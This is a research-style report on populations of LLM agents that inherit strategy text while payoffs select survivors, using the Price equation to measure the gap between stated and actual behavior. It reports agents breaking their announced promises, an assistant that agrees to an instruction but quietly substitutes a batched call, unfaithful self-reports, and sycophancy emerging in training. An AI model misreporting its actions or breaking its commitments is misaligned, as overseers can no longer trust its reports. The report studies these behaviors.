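# What is passed on when strategies are inherited as text but selected by their payoffs

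## How strategies are inherited as text while payoffs decide who survives

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. An AI agent is such a model running within software that gives it instructions, reports what has happened so far, and carries out the actions it writes down. Researchers have begun to run populations of these agents over many generations, replacing unsuccessful agents with new ones. In some populations, a new agent inherits ordinary prose from its predecessors, such as a strategy for a game or a page of working instructions. But which agents are replaced depends on the payoffs from their actions. What an agent does can differ from what its text describes, and then it is hard to tell what the population is preserving.

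In this report, the base model is the trained language model that reads the text and acts. The system prompt is the text that an operator places before everything else the model reads. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, *a* = (*m*, *h*), where *m* is the model and *h* is the "harness" of prompts, memory, tools and skills around it. Two agents with the same *m* are different agents if their harnesses differ. In the populations discussed here, *m* usually stays fixed, and the part of *h* that matters is the inherited text, which is the written strategy, persona or instruction that an agent receives from earlier ones. A successor is an agent that starts from inherited text. Its enacted behavior is what it then does, as recorded in its moves, donations or tool calls.

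### Once round the loop

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a very simple version of the process in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts.

Each agent first read its prompt. The founders' prompts were reworded versions of a two-sentence original, which introduced the agent as an assistant for an arithmetic-answering service and told it to submit its number through a tool. The agent then received the round's problem, worked on it at whatever length it chose, and submitted an answer. Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, the experimenters fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they ignored mistakes and charged one unit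 for every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace it, the program picked at random one of the five most profitable survivors and had the base model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The successor received the new prompt and its own 1,000 units, but no memory of what its parent had done.

The agents were not told the payment rule and got no feedback on their answers. Even so, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. Much of this follows from what agents needed to do to stay solvent. With fines, an agent had to be right about 80% of the time to keep its balance steady. With token charges, an agent writing 310 tokens a round, about the starting average, lost 210 units each round and went bankrupt in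 its fifth. Payments in that market did not depend on accuracy, but agents that wrote less also made more mistakes (across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82), so selection for short answers also lowered accuracy.

In other designs, a successor may receive an exact copy of the text, or may compose its own strategy after reading advice from survivors, as in Vallinder and Hughes's 2024 experiment. In all these designs, selection depends on the payoffs from behavior, but successors receive text.

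### What makes it evolution

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) sets out the three conditions biologists use as a standard test for whether a population will evolve by natural selection. Individuals must differ in form or behavior (variation), the different types must survive and reproduce at different rates (selection), and parents and offspring must be correlated in how much each contributes to future generations (transmission). Lewontin deliberately named no mechanism of inheritance, and he counted cultural as well as genetic inheritance.

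In the arithmetic markets, variation comes from rewriting, selection comes from bankruptcy and the choice of parents from the top five, and transmission is supposed to come from the handed-down prompt. Other mechanisms can fill these roles. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents propose rules in plain language, learn from the outcomes they observe, and vote on one rule for the group. The winning rule is then broadcast to every agent for the next round, so the process doesn't require any agents to die.

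Transmission is the condition a designer can most easily take for granted. Lewontin's 1970 wording requires fitness, meaning success in leaving successors, to be heritable. A program can copy a prompt exactly and still fail this condition if the payoff of the agent that reads the copy is no closer to its parent's than to that of any other member of the population. *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a later version, from 1985, which instead requires offspring to resemble their parents in their traits. That resemblance helps only if those traits affected the payoff, and giving parent and offspring the same text does not guarantee this.

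Philosophers of biology call what is copied a replicator, and they distinguish it from an interactor, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines as "an entity on which selection acts directly". Here the text is the replicator and the agent in play is the interactor. Only the base model's reading of the text connects them.

### Two games

Much of the evidence in later sections comes from two games, both of which pit a player's own earnings against the joint good.

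In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* labels the four payoffs: the reward *R* for joint cooperation, the punishment *P* for joint defection, the temptation *T* for a lone defector and the sucker's payoff *S* for a lone cooperator. The dilemma requires *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. The usual values, which New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* also uses, are 5, 3, 1 and 0, in that order. Each cell below gives the first player's points, then the second's.

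| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection earns more whatever the other player does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), yet two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3. In the iterated version, the same two players meet repeatedly, and each can base its next move on what the other did before. Over ten rounds, joint cooperation earns each player 30 points, compared with 10 for joint defection. Game theorists usually also require that 2*R* exceed *T* + *S*, so that taking turns exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next move from the history so far, and many such rules can be written in one English sentence.

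In the donor game, also called the donation game, a giver bears a cost *c* and a receiver gains a larger benefit *b*. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. If both donate, each nets *b* − *c*. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one donates, the donor loses *c* and the other gains *b*. In the labels above, *T* = *b*, *R* = *b* − *c*, *P* = 0 and *S* = −*c*, so the two-way donor game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. In the one-way form, the receiver may never get the chance to help the giver in return, but cooperation can rest on reputation. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes how other members of the population watch the donor and may treat it better or worse later. Some versions let the giver choose how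 much to donate, not just whether to donate.

### Three places where words and behavior part

A hypothetical agent plays the donor game repeatedly with one partner. In each round, both players may give up to ten units, and each receives double what the other gives. The agent's inherited text is the sentence "match what your partner gave".

Problems can start when the model interprets the strategy text. Suppose the text tells an agent to match its partner's gift, but the agent gives back 4 units each round when the partner gives 6. The agent receives 12 and gives 4, for a net gain of 8, while exact matching would gain it 6. After ten rounds, that is 80 units instead of 60. The say-do gap is the difference between the behavior described in an agent's text and what the agent does, and here the gap increases the agent's payoff. The gap can arise without deceit. "Match" might mean giving the same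 number of units or the same share of one's holdings. On the opening move there is no gift to match, so the base model has to choose an amount itself. Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a 4 one time and a 6 another.

The agent that gives 4 will tend to outlast the one that gives 6, and its text will go to a successor. But the text is still "match what your partner gave", so it doesn't pass on the lower giving that the payoff rewarded. If the agent gave 4 by luck, its successor is as likely to give 6 as any other agent that reads the text, and the advantage ends with the original agent. If the base model habitually gives too little, the successor probably will too, but so will every other agent with the same model and text. Selection then can't favor one of these agents over another, and the behavior persists because the model persists.

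An agent's description of its own behavior can also be wrong. Suppose the operator asks the agent how it played, in order to pass the answer on as advice, and the agent writes that it matched its partner every round. This is a self-explanation, an agent's own account of how or why it acted, and it is faithful only if it names what actually produced the behavior. The agent may simply have paraphrased its prompt without consulting its record of moves. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about studying groups of agents because the agents communicate in natural language, but they also warn that self-reports can be deceptive or incomplete and need checking against other evidence. An inaccurate account can also keep a profitable behavior from being inherited. If the agent had instead written "I gave about two thirds of what my partner gave", the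 text would have included the profitable behavior, and a successor could have inherited it even if it began as luck.

Finally, rewriting can change a strategy. A model asked to rewrite "match what your partner gave" might produce "reciprocate your partner's generosity", and a generation later "be generous and fair". Each step is a reasonable paraphrase, yet the last version no longer tells an agent to give little to a partner who gives little. Such changes are noise if their direction varies at random, but if they always go in the same direction, whatever the payoffs, the population has a rewriting bias, and even a small bias can add up over ten or twenty generations. Pilgrim and colleagues explicitly allowed their rewriting model to add or remove constraints and to change the framing. They also ran a population without payoffs to see how rewriting alone would change it.

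### The same problem in human organizations

Management scholars described a version of this long before language models existed. In 1974, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön argued that people have two theories of their own action. Their espoused theory is the one they give when asked to explain or justify what they do, and their theory-in-use is the one that actually governs their behavior. *Chris Argyris*, a profile on infed.org, gives the example of someone who rushes out of the office citing a crisis with a client but is really leaving out of boredom with the paperwork.

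Argyris and Schön later extended the idea to whole organizations in *Organizational Learning II* (1996). An organization's charts, policy statements and job descriptions often fail to match what its members do, so an observer has to infer its theory-in-use from the pattern of their activity. Several reconstructions may fit that pattern, and each is a hypothesis to test against further observation. The same holds for anyone trying to identify the strategy an agent actually follows.

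Argyris and Schön use the United States Army as an example of continuity. Over fifty years its personnel turn over completely and its weapons change, so they reason that if anything makes it the same army, it is the continuity in how it handles matters like command, promotion and training. Recruits can learn those practices by serving beside people who already follow them. A successor in the arithmetic markets can't learn this way, because it gets a prompt and never observes its parent at work.

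The comparison with organizations has limits. An organization's policy statement may be mostly justification, whereas an agent's inherited text also helps to produce its behavior. Argyris (1998), in *Organizational Behavior*, reports that most people are unaware of the discrepancy between what they say and what they do, especially while they are producing it, and ties it to habits of avoiding embarrassment and threat. A language model may not have the same reasons. The distinction between stated and actual behavior still transfers reasonably well, and Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, applies it to AI agents. In Shin's opening example, an auditor tells an assistant to open fifty files one at a time. The assistant agrees but covers all fifty with a single batched call, and the substitution is visible only in the log of its tool calls.

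### Inherited text in deployed agents

Outside the laboratory, agents already inherit text routinely. Each session of Claude Code, a coding agent, starts with an empty context, so it is in effect a successor to earlier sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, two kinds of file carry information between sessions: instructions that people write (CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md) and notes that the agent writes for itself. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index of those notes, MEMORY.md, load at the start of every conversation. Anthropic describes both kinds of text as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not promise strict compliance. Users who need an action blocked whatever the model outputs must write a hook, a command that the surrounding software runs automatically.

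Strategies can also be passed on as skills. A skill is a folder built around a file called SKILL.md, which contains instructions for some kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) advises users to have Claude write its successful approaches and common mistakes into a skill, and looks forward to agents that create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. An agent first loads only a description of at most 1,024 characters for each skill and uses it to choose which skill to open, as *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) explains. A skill with a good description and poor instructions can therefore still be used often. *Designer-RSI* (2026), a graphic design agent, updates its skill files from user traffic, gives each one a version number and a status (candidate, stable or deprecated), and stores each skill's performance statistics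 outside the file.

Memory files can also hold a persona. Najarro and colleagues describe six agents built on the open-source framework OpenClaw. The agents kept their identity, memory and routines in files such as SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, which they could edit while running.

Most of these systems have inheritance without selection by payoffs. In Claude Code, for example, a note stays until the user or the agent edits or deletes it, whether or not it has produced any payoff. Spore.fun, a platform that Najarro and colleagues also review, comes closer to combining inheritance with selection. Its agents operate on social media and in blockchain markets, and they can produce descendants that inherit parts of the parent's configuration with mutations. Selection pressure comes from market prices and online attention, and no experimenter sets the payoffs.

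## Calculating how much of the selection reaches the next generation

In two papers, published in 1970 and 1972, George Price gave an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It divides the change into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. An operator can apply it once to what the agents' texts state and once to what the agents do, then compare the results to see how much of the selection on behavior has reached the successors.

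Take a population of agents that make donations. Let *z* be the donation an agent's text states, *y* the donation it actually makes, and *w* its payoff, and let each agent leave successors in proportion to its payoff. For the text, the Price equation is:

change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean *w* + E(*w*·Δ*z*) / mean *w*

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their averages. It is positive if agents that state larger donations tend to earn more, and negative if they tend to earn less. Δ*z* is the difference between a successor's stated donation and its parent's, and E means the average over all parents. Multiplying Δ*z* by *w* makes a parent with many successors count for more. Dividing by mean *w* removes the units of payoff. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

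A successor's text states *z* + Δ*z*, so the successors' average is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)) / mean *w*. After subtracting the parents' average, the parts containing *z* combine into the covariance term, and the remaining part, which contains Δ*z*, is the transmission term.

None of this depends on genes. *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* (El Mouden, André and colleagues, 2014) uses the equation to define fitness and selection for culture. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) illustrates the idea with songs. It defines a singer's cultural fitness as the number of people who learn from that singer, and gives every learner five teachers. The same calculation works for agents that write a strategy after reading advice from several survivors, if each survivor gets a share of the credit for the new strategy.

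The equation can't forecast anything, since it only rearranges numbers that the operator already has. Critics have called it empty, and Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. But the rearrangement shows whether a change came from selection, which the operator can't see from a log of texts, payoffs and parentage alone.

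### Four agents

In each of the two populations below, agents that give 50 earn 1 and agents that give 20 earn 2. An agent leaves one successor for every unit it earns, so the four agents in each population leave six successors.

| Agent | Matched: states | gives | earns | Shuffled: states | gives | earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 20 | 2 |
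| C | 20 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 50 | 1 |

In the matched population, every agent does what its text says. Two of the six successors inherit a text that states 50 and four inherit one that states 20, so the mean stated value falls from 35 to 30. In the equation, the average of *w* times *z* is 45 and the product of the averages is 1.5 × 35 = 52.5. The covariance is −7.5, and dividing it by the mean payoff of 1.5 gives −5. With exact copying, the transmission term is zero. The successors also do what their texts say, so actual giving falls to 30.

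In the shuffled population, an agent's text does not predict how much it gives. Selection on behavior is as strong as before, with the parents' giving averaging 30 when weighted by payoff and 35 when unweighted. But three successors inherit a text that states 50 and three inherit one that states 20, so the stated mean stays at 35. Giving also stays at 35, because an agent with either text is as likely to give 50 as 20. When the equation is applied to *y* instead of *z*, the selection term is −5 and the transmission term is +5. The transmission term is positive because successors of low givers give on average 15 more than their parents, successors of high givers give 15 less, and the low givers have twice as many successors.

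How much of the selection reaches the next generation depends on whether differences between texts go with differences in behavior, not on the average say-do gap. In the shuffled population, the average gap is zero, since the texts state 35 on average and the agents give 35 on average, yet selection on behavior has no lasting effect. If every agent instead gave exactly 15 less than its text stated, all of them would break their word, but the texts would still predict who gives more, and the full effect of selection would reach the next generation.

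### Adding a rewriting bias

Now suppose the base model rewrites each text before passing it on and always raises the stated donation by 5. The transmission term for the text becomes +5. In the matched population, this cancels the −5 from selection, so stated and actual giving both stay at 35. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes a similar opposition in biology, where selection often improves a trait while transmission degrades it. In the shuffled population, selection does not affect the text, so stated generosity rises to 40 while giving remains at 35, and anyone who read only the prompts would wrongly conclude that the population was becoming more generous.

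A steady trend in the texts is therefore weak evidence of selection. Nettle shows this with three simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Songs become simpler at almost the same rate in all three. In the first, learners prefer teachers with simple songs, and the covariance term is negative. In the second, they choose teachers at random but forget some of the details, and the term is near zero. In the third, they prefer teachers with complex songs but simplify what they learn by more than their preference adds, and the term is positive.

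A bias that varies from text to text is harder to handle. Suppose that in the matched population the model adds 10 to texts that state 50 and leaves the others alone. An operator who rewrote each text once and ignored payoffs would still find an average change of +5. But agents whose texts state 50 have fewer successors, so the transmission term is only about +3.3 and the stated mean falls by about 1.7. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives an alternative form that uses the unweighted average and moves the difference into the covariance. This form suits a bias measured separately from payoffs, but Frank sees no reason to insist on either version.

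Some populations also take in newcomers without parents, such as agents whose prompts a person has just written. Frank describes an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that adds a separate term for newcomers. If a quarter of the next generation in the matched population were newcomers whose texts state 60, the stated mean would rise to 37.5, even though selection among the inherited texts still favored 20.

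### Copying the record instead of the text

The selection on giving in the shuffled population is lost only because successors inherit their parents' texts rather than their records of play. If each successor instead receives its parent's record and repeats the donations in it, four of the six give 20 and two give 50, so mean giving falls to 30. If the successors also receive the old texts but don't act on them, the mean stated in the texts stays at 35, and the texts no longer describe the population even on average.

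### The share that gets through

Most real populations will lie somewhere between matched and shuffled. A simple formula covers the cases in between, under four assumptions:

- Payoff is linear in behavior: *w* = *a* + *b*·*y*.
- Behavior depends linearly on the text: *y* = *c* + *k*·*z* + *e*, where *e* is the agent's deviation from what its text predicts. Deviations average zero and are uncorrelated with *z*.
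- Successors receive exact copies of the text.
- Successors do not inherit their parents' deviations.

The selection differential, *S*, is the difference between the parents' payoff-weighted giving and their simple average. By the covariance term, it is Cov(*w*, *y*) / mean *w*, which equals *b*·Var(*y*) / mean *w*. (The variance, Var, is the average squared distance from the mean.) For the text, the same term is Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean *w*, which equals *b*·*k*·Var(*z*) / mean *w*. Successors turn text into behavior by the same rule as their parents, so each unit of change in the text changes their giving by *k*. The response, *R*, is the change in giving from parents to successors:

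*R* = *b*·*k*²·Var(*z*) / mean *w*

Dividing *R* by *S* gives *k*²·Var(*z*) / Var(*y*), which is the square of the correlation *r* between text and behavior, so *R* = *r*²·*S*. All of the selection reaches the next generation in the matched population, where *r* is 1, and none does in the shuffled population, where *r* is 0.

With *r* = 0.5, a quarter of *S* reaches the next generation's behavior, because the imperfect link between text and behavior halves the effect twice, once when payoffs select the texts and again when successors act on them. Take eight agents. Of the four whose texts state 50, three give 50 and one gives 20. Of the four whose texts state 20, three give 20 and one gives 50. Payoffs are as before, so *S* is again −5. Texts that state 50 get five successors and texts that state 20 get seven, which lowers the stated mean by 2.5, half of *S*. The successors follow their texts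 as loosely as the first agents did, so their mean giving falls by only half of 2.5, or 1.25.

Squaring *r* also removes its sign. If the agents that state 50 all give 20 and the agents that state 20 all give 50, *r* is −1, so *r*² is 1 and the full effect of selection reaches the next generation. Mean giving falls to 30 while the stated mean rises to 40.

The share of the selection that reaches the next generation also depends on how long agents live. Suppose that text accounts for a quarter of the variance in giving in a single round and that the rest is luck, independent from round to round. Over a life of twelve rounds, most of the luck averages out, and text accounts for 80% of the variance in an agent's average donation. The response is no larger in units of donation, because *S* is smaller when luck accounts for less of the variation that selection acts on.

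### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have long used a formula of the same form, *R* = *h*²*S*. If a farmer breeds only from cows that produce 10 liters more milk than the herd average (*S*), and the heritability *h*² is 0.3, the daughters should produce about 3 liters more than the herd did (*R*). Frank derives the formula from the Price equation by splitting a trait into a part that parents transmit and a part they don't. Heritability is the variance of the transmitted part divided by the variance of the whole trait. In a population of agents, the transmitted part of giving is the part that the text predicts, and its share of the variance is *r*².

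How much selection counts as transmitted depends on the predictor used. *The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) argues that any split between transmitted and untransmitted selection rests on a hypothesis about what causes the trait. A successor inherits the whole text, not just the number in it. If agent B's prompt in the shuffled population also contained the words "unless funds are low", that clause might be why B gave 20, and B's successors would inherit it. The correlation with the stated donation would then understate how much selection is transmitted. An operator can check by having several fresh agents play from each text and measuring the share of the variance in giving that lies between texts rather than between agents with the same text. This share reflects the effect of the whole wording.

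Breeders choose parents by the trait itself, so they know what caused the difference in reproduction. In other populations, something else may raise both the trait and the payoff. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, studied 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, a small Australian songbird, over 26 breeding seasons. Heavier nestlings survived more often, and body mass was 17% heritable, so the breeder's equation predicts heavier birds over time, but average mass has not changed. Hajduk and colleagues used the birds' pedigree to estimate the genetic part of the link between mass and survival, and got a figure slightly below zero, though with wide uncertainty. They suspected that good years and good weeks for hatching made nestlings heavier and more likely to survive.

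The same thing can happen with agents. An agent told to match its partner will give more and earn more when it happens to draw a generous partner. Giving then correlates with high payoffs, but successors don't inherit the partner, so multiplying *S* by *r*² would predict a rise in giving that doesn't happen. It is safer to compute the covariance between *w* and the giving that each text predicts, which is the counterpart of what Hajduk and colleagues estimated from the pedigree.

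Many designs keep only the top-earning half of the agents, or replace only those that go bankrupt. In such designs *w* should be the number of successors an agent leaves, which isn't linear in *y*. The Price equation remains exact, but the *r*² formula needs another assumption to replace linear payoffs. It still holds if the average stated donation among agents who actually donate the same amount is a linear function of that amount, as it is when stated and actual donations follow a joint bell curve. Breeders make a similar assumption, and *An alternative to the breeder's and Lande's equations* (2013) points out that selection itself pushes a population away from the bell curve. An *r* measured in the first generation may therefore be wrong by the fifth.

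### Changing the base model

Both *k* and the deviations come from the base model, so replacing the model can change behavior without changing the text. Suppose the operator of the matched population switches to a model that gives 10 less than its text states. The successors' texts average 30, as before, but their giving averages 20. The equation for *y* then has a selection term of −5 and a transmission term of −15 + 5 = −10.

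Selection accounts for 5 of the total fall of 15, and the second term accounts for the other 10. Frank stresses that the second term covers everything the selection term leaves out, so it combines the effects of a new model, a changed tool and a rewriting bias. To separate them, the operator can run the old texts on the new model before any selection. The new model may also follow texts more or less closely than the old one, which changes *r*.

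In some populations the model is inherited too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who each choose a model and a general attitude for their assistant, and it treats the model and the attitude as two genes. Less successful users tend to imitate more successful ones, so selection can preserve a habit of the base model, and a correlation based on the text alone would miss it.

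### Payoffs that depend on the other players

In the four-agent example, giving 20 always earns 2. In a real game, the payoff depends on the other players' strategies, and selection changes how common each strategy is. For example, suppose randomly paired agents play the ten-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, some with the text "cooperate first, then copy your partner's last move" and the others with "always defect". As before, two copiers earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each. When a copier meets a defector, the copier earns 9 and the defector earns 14.

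If copiers are a fraction *p* of a large population, their average payoff is 9 + 21*p* and defectors' is 10 + 4*p*. Copiers do better only when *p* is above 1/17, or about 6%. The covariance between the copying text and payoff is negative below that share and positive above it, even though the texts and the agents' readings of them stay the same. An operator who measures selection in one generation and projects it forward could get even the direction wrong if newcomers or chance then move the population across that threshold.

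Gardner describes how biologists divide the covariance when partners affect one another. One part comes from the effect of an agent's trait on its own payoff, and the other from the effect of its partners' traits on that payoff. The second part matters most when partners resemble each other, for instance because the program pairs successors of the same parent. Giving can then spread even though it directly lowers the giver's payoff, because agents with generous texts tend to meet generous partners.

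### Traits that change together

Selection on one trait can move another that earns nothing. In 1983 Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to separate the two effects by regressing fitness on several traits at once. For a trait *x* that changes along with giving, *y*, Frank's version of their result comes to:

Cov(*w*, *x*) = (effect of *x* on *w*)·Var(*x*) + (effect of *y* on *w*)·Cov(*x*, *y*)

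Each effect is the change in payoff per unit of one trait with the other held fixed. Even if *x* has no effect of its own on payoff, it will change if it varies along with *y* and *y* affects payoff. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) recounts one of Lande and Arnold's examples, a regression on bugs that Arnold collected along Lake Michigan after a storm. It showed selection for shorter wings but a larger thorax, although both traits are measures of body size.

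Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found such an effect inside a single model. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers, and added a hint from the user to each question. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Agreeing with the user was never rewarded in itself, but it was correlated with being correct. The selection term of the Price equation, summed over the training run, closely matched the measured change. The population here is a model's possible answers rather than agents with inherited texts, but the arithmetic is the same.

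Among agents that inherit text, traits can be tied together in two ways. The base model may link them, as with accuracy and token use in the arithmetic markets. Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.78 between those two traits in every condition, including the one without payoffs, so selection did not create it. Two instructions may also be tied because they are in the same prompt. If agents C and D in the matched population also carry the line "keep messages under ten words", four of the six successors inherit it, and its share rises from a half to two thirds even though it has no effect on payoff. Lande and Arnold's regression can't separate the effects of the two instructions, because no agent has one without the other. The operator would have to write prompts that separate them and see how agents with those prompts fare.

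## Checking whether agents do what their text says

The share of selection that reaches successors depends on how closely agents' behavior follows their text. For the populations in the last section, this figure was assumed. Researchers have measured it in real language models, mostly one agent at a time and outside any evolving population. In their results, agents range from following their text almost perfectly to hardly following it at all. The results vary partly because the models and tasks differ, and partly because the researchers counted different things.

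### Three ways to measure the gap

The adherence rate is the share of an agent's choices that fit its text. If the text is "offer half" and the agent offers half in 45 games out of 50, the rate is 90%. For a text like "be fair", somebody has to decide which offers count as fair, and the rate depends on that decision.

Stated minus actual compliance compares an agent's words with a log of its actions. Shin defines it as the share of sessions in which the agent agrees to an instruction minus the share in which it carries the instruction out. An agent that agrees in all ten sessions and complies in three has a gap of 70 percentage points. But subtracting the two shares can hide broken promises. If an agent agrees in five sessions and complies only in five others, its gap is zero even though it never did what it agreed to do. Counting the sessions in which the agent agreed but did not comply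 avoids this.

In the swap test, the operator gives the agent a different text (or none), keeps the model, task and partners the same, and looks for a change in behavior. An agent that offers half in 90% of games under "offer half" might do so under any text because the base model favors even splits. Its adherence would then be high even though the text had no effect. Conversely, the agents in the last section that all gave 15 less than their texts stated had an adherence rate of zero, but changing the stated amount would change their giving by the same amount. The swap test is therefore more useful than the adherence rate for someone running a population, and it also gives an estimate of *k* for the *r*² formula. The operator also has to run the same text twice to see how much behavior varies by chance.

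Some texts require actions the agent can't take. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes promises an agent lacks the means to keep from those it could keep but later breaks. An agent whose text is "never trade again with a partner who cheated you" can't follow that rule if it keeps no record of past partners. The problem is there as soon as the text is written, and a model that follows instructions more closely won't fix it.

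### Strategies in games

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 such games with six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The players had up to five rounds to divide $10 and got nothing if they failed to agree. Each agent's prompt made it greedy, fair or selfless, and for each offer the agent picked a strategy from a menu ranging from very greedy to very generous.

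Agents usually followed their assigned beliefs. In their opening moves, greedy agents chose a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, fair agents chose a fair one in 848 of 900, and selfless agents chose a generous one in 740 of 899. The comparison changes only the assigned belief, so it also works as a swap test, and the effect on menu choices is close to the largest possible.

The agents' splits differed less than their labels would suggest. Greedy proposers ended up with 60–64% of the pot on average, though Yadav and colleagues had set 70% as the least they should demand. Haggling could explain part of the shortfall, but even in opening offers, before any offer had been rejected, greedy and selfless agents strayed further from their benchmarks than fair agents did. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative pulls them toward an even split, but they didn't test models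 without that training.

The main weakness is that the agents labeled their own offers, so the high adherence figures partly reflect a model's ability to pick the menu item that matches its prompt. The labels were also ambiguous, because the menu did not specify whom an "unfavorable" offer was unfavorable to. Selfless responders who reported accepting such an offer received $4.37 of the $10 on average. Anyone citing this work should use the version corrected in October 2026, because the original analysis included combinations of belief and strategy that never occurred.

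Agents can also follow strategies that they write themselves. In *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, Sreedhar and Chilton (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write strategies for five rounds of the game and then play them. One strategy, for example, was to open with an offer of $0.50 out of $1 and cut it to $0.40 after several acceptances. When each player was a separate agent, 12 of 80 games departed from what human players would do. All 12 errors were in the strategies rather than the play. In a typical one, a "greedy" receiver's strategy was to accept anything above $0.40. The agent followed its text, but the text did not match the personality it was supposed to express. When a single model wrote the moves for both players, play went wrong in 9 of 40 games with GPT-3.5 and 5 of 40 with GPT-4. These were short games with simple thresholds, and both models are now old.

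### Strategies that require inference

The ultimatum agents had little to work out. An agent following a strategy such as "learn your partner's habits and play the best reply" has more to do, since it must observe its partner, form a belief and act on it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested these steps in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one of their games, the agent repeatedly chose A or B against an opponent who picked at random with fixed odds, which the agent had to infer from past rounds.

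Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model that reads a language model's internal activations, to recover the opponent's odds. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked. The researchers then worked out the best reply to each decoded estimate, and that reply would have earned a higher payoff than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play. The models also did not make good use of the odds they reported in words.

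Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt affected the agents' choices more than the internal beliefs did, but it did not reliably raise their payoffs. A text can therefore change what agents do without making them act as it implies. The clearest limitation is that the prompt asked for only a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models favored particular action letters, which explains some of the poor play.

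*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related failure called the knowing-doing gap, in which a model writes out a correct algorithm and then fails to execute it. Running the algorithm in an external program avoids this problem, which is one reason to pass on some strategies as code.

### Promises

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-round games with three to five players. In one game, players decide how many fish to take from a lake that collapses if they take too many. Each model read the rules, the move it had "publicly announced" and the moves the others had announced, and then chose in private. On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

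Shi and colleagues assigned the models every possible combination of these announcements, rather than letting the models make their own, so that all models would face the same choices. Some were promises with little point, such as volunteering for a costly task when another player had already volunteered and only one was needed. The prompt also told each model to maximize its payout, so a model that broke a costly promise was following one part of its prompt and going against another.

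If announcements are spread evenly over the moves, an agent that completely ignored its own announcement would break it half the time in the three games with two moves and five-sixths of the time in the three games with six. That averages to 66.7% if all six games count equally. GPT-5-mini broke its announcements 66.7% of the time at every group size, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were within three points of that, so these models' announcements seem to have made almost no difference to their moves. Qwen3-30B's rate is so far below 66.7% that its announcements must have influenced its moves. The same data could be used for a direct swap test that holds the other players' announcements fixed and changes only the agent's own.

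The models broke promises 72.9% of the time when doing so would raise an agent's payoff without hurting the group, compared with 38.4% when it would hurt the group. Shi and colleagues also had another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most of the nine models, more than half of these reasoning traces contained little or no acknowledgment that the agent was breaking a promise.

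Messages that agents write themselves can steady their behavior. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play ten rounds of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In half the pairs, each agent sent its partner one sentence before every move. Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Agents with messages also cooperated more and earned more.

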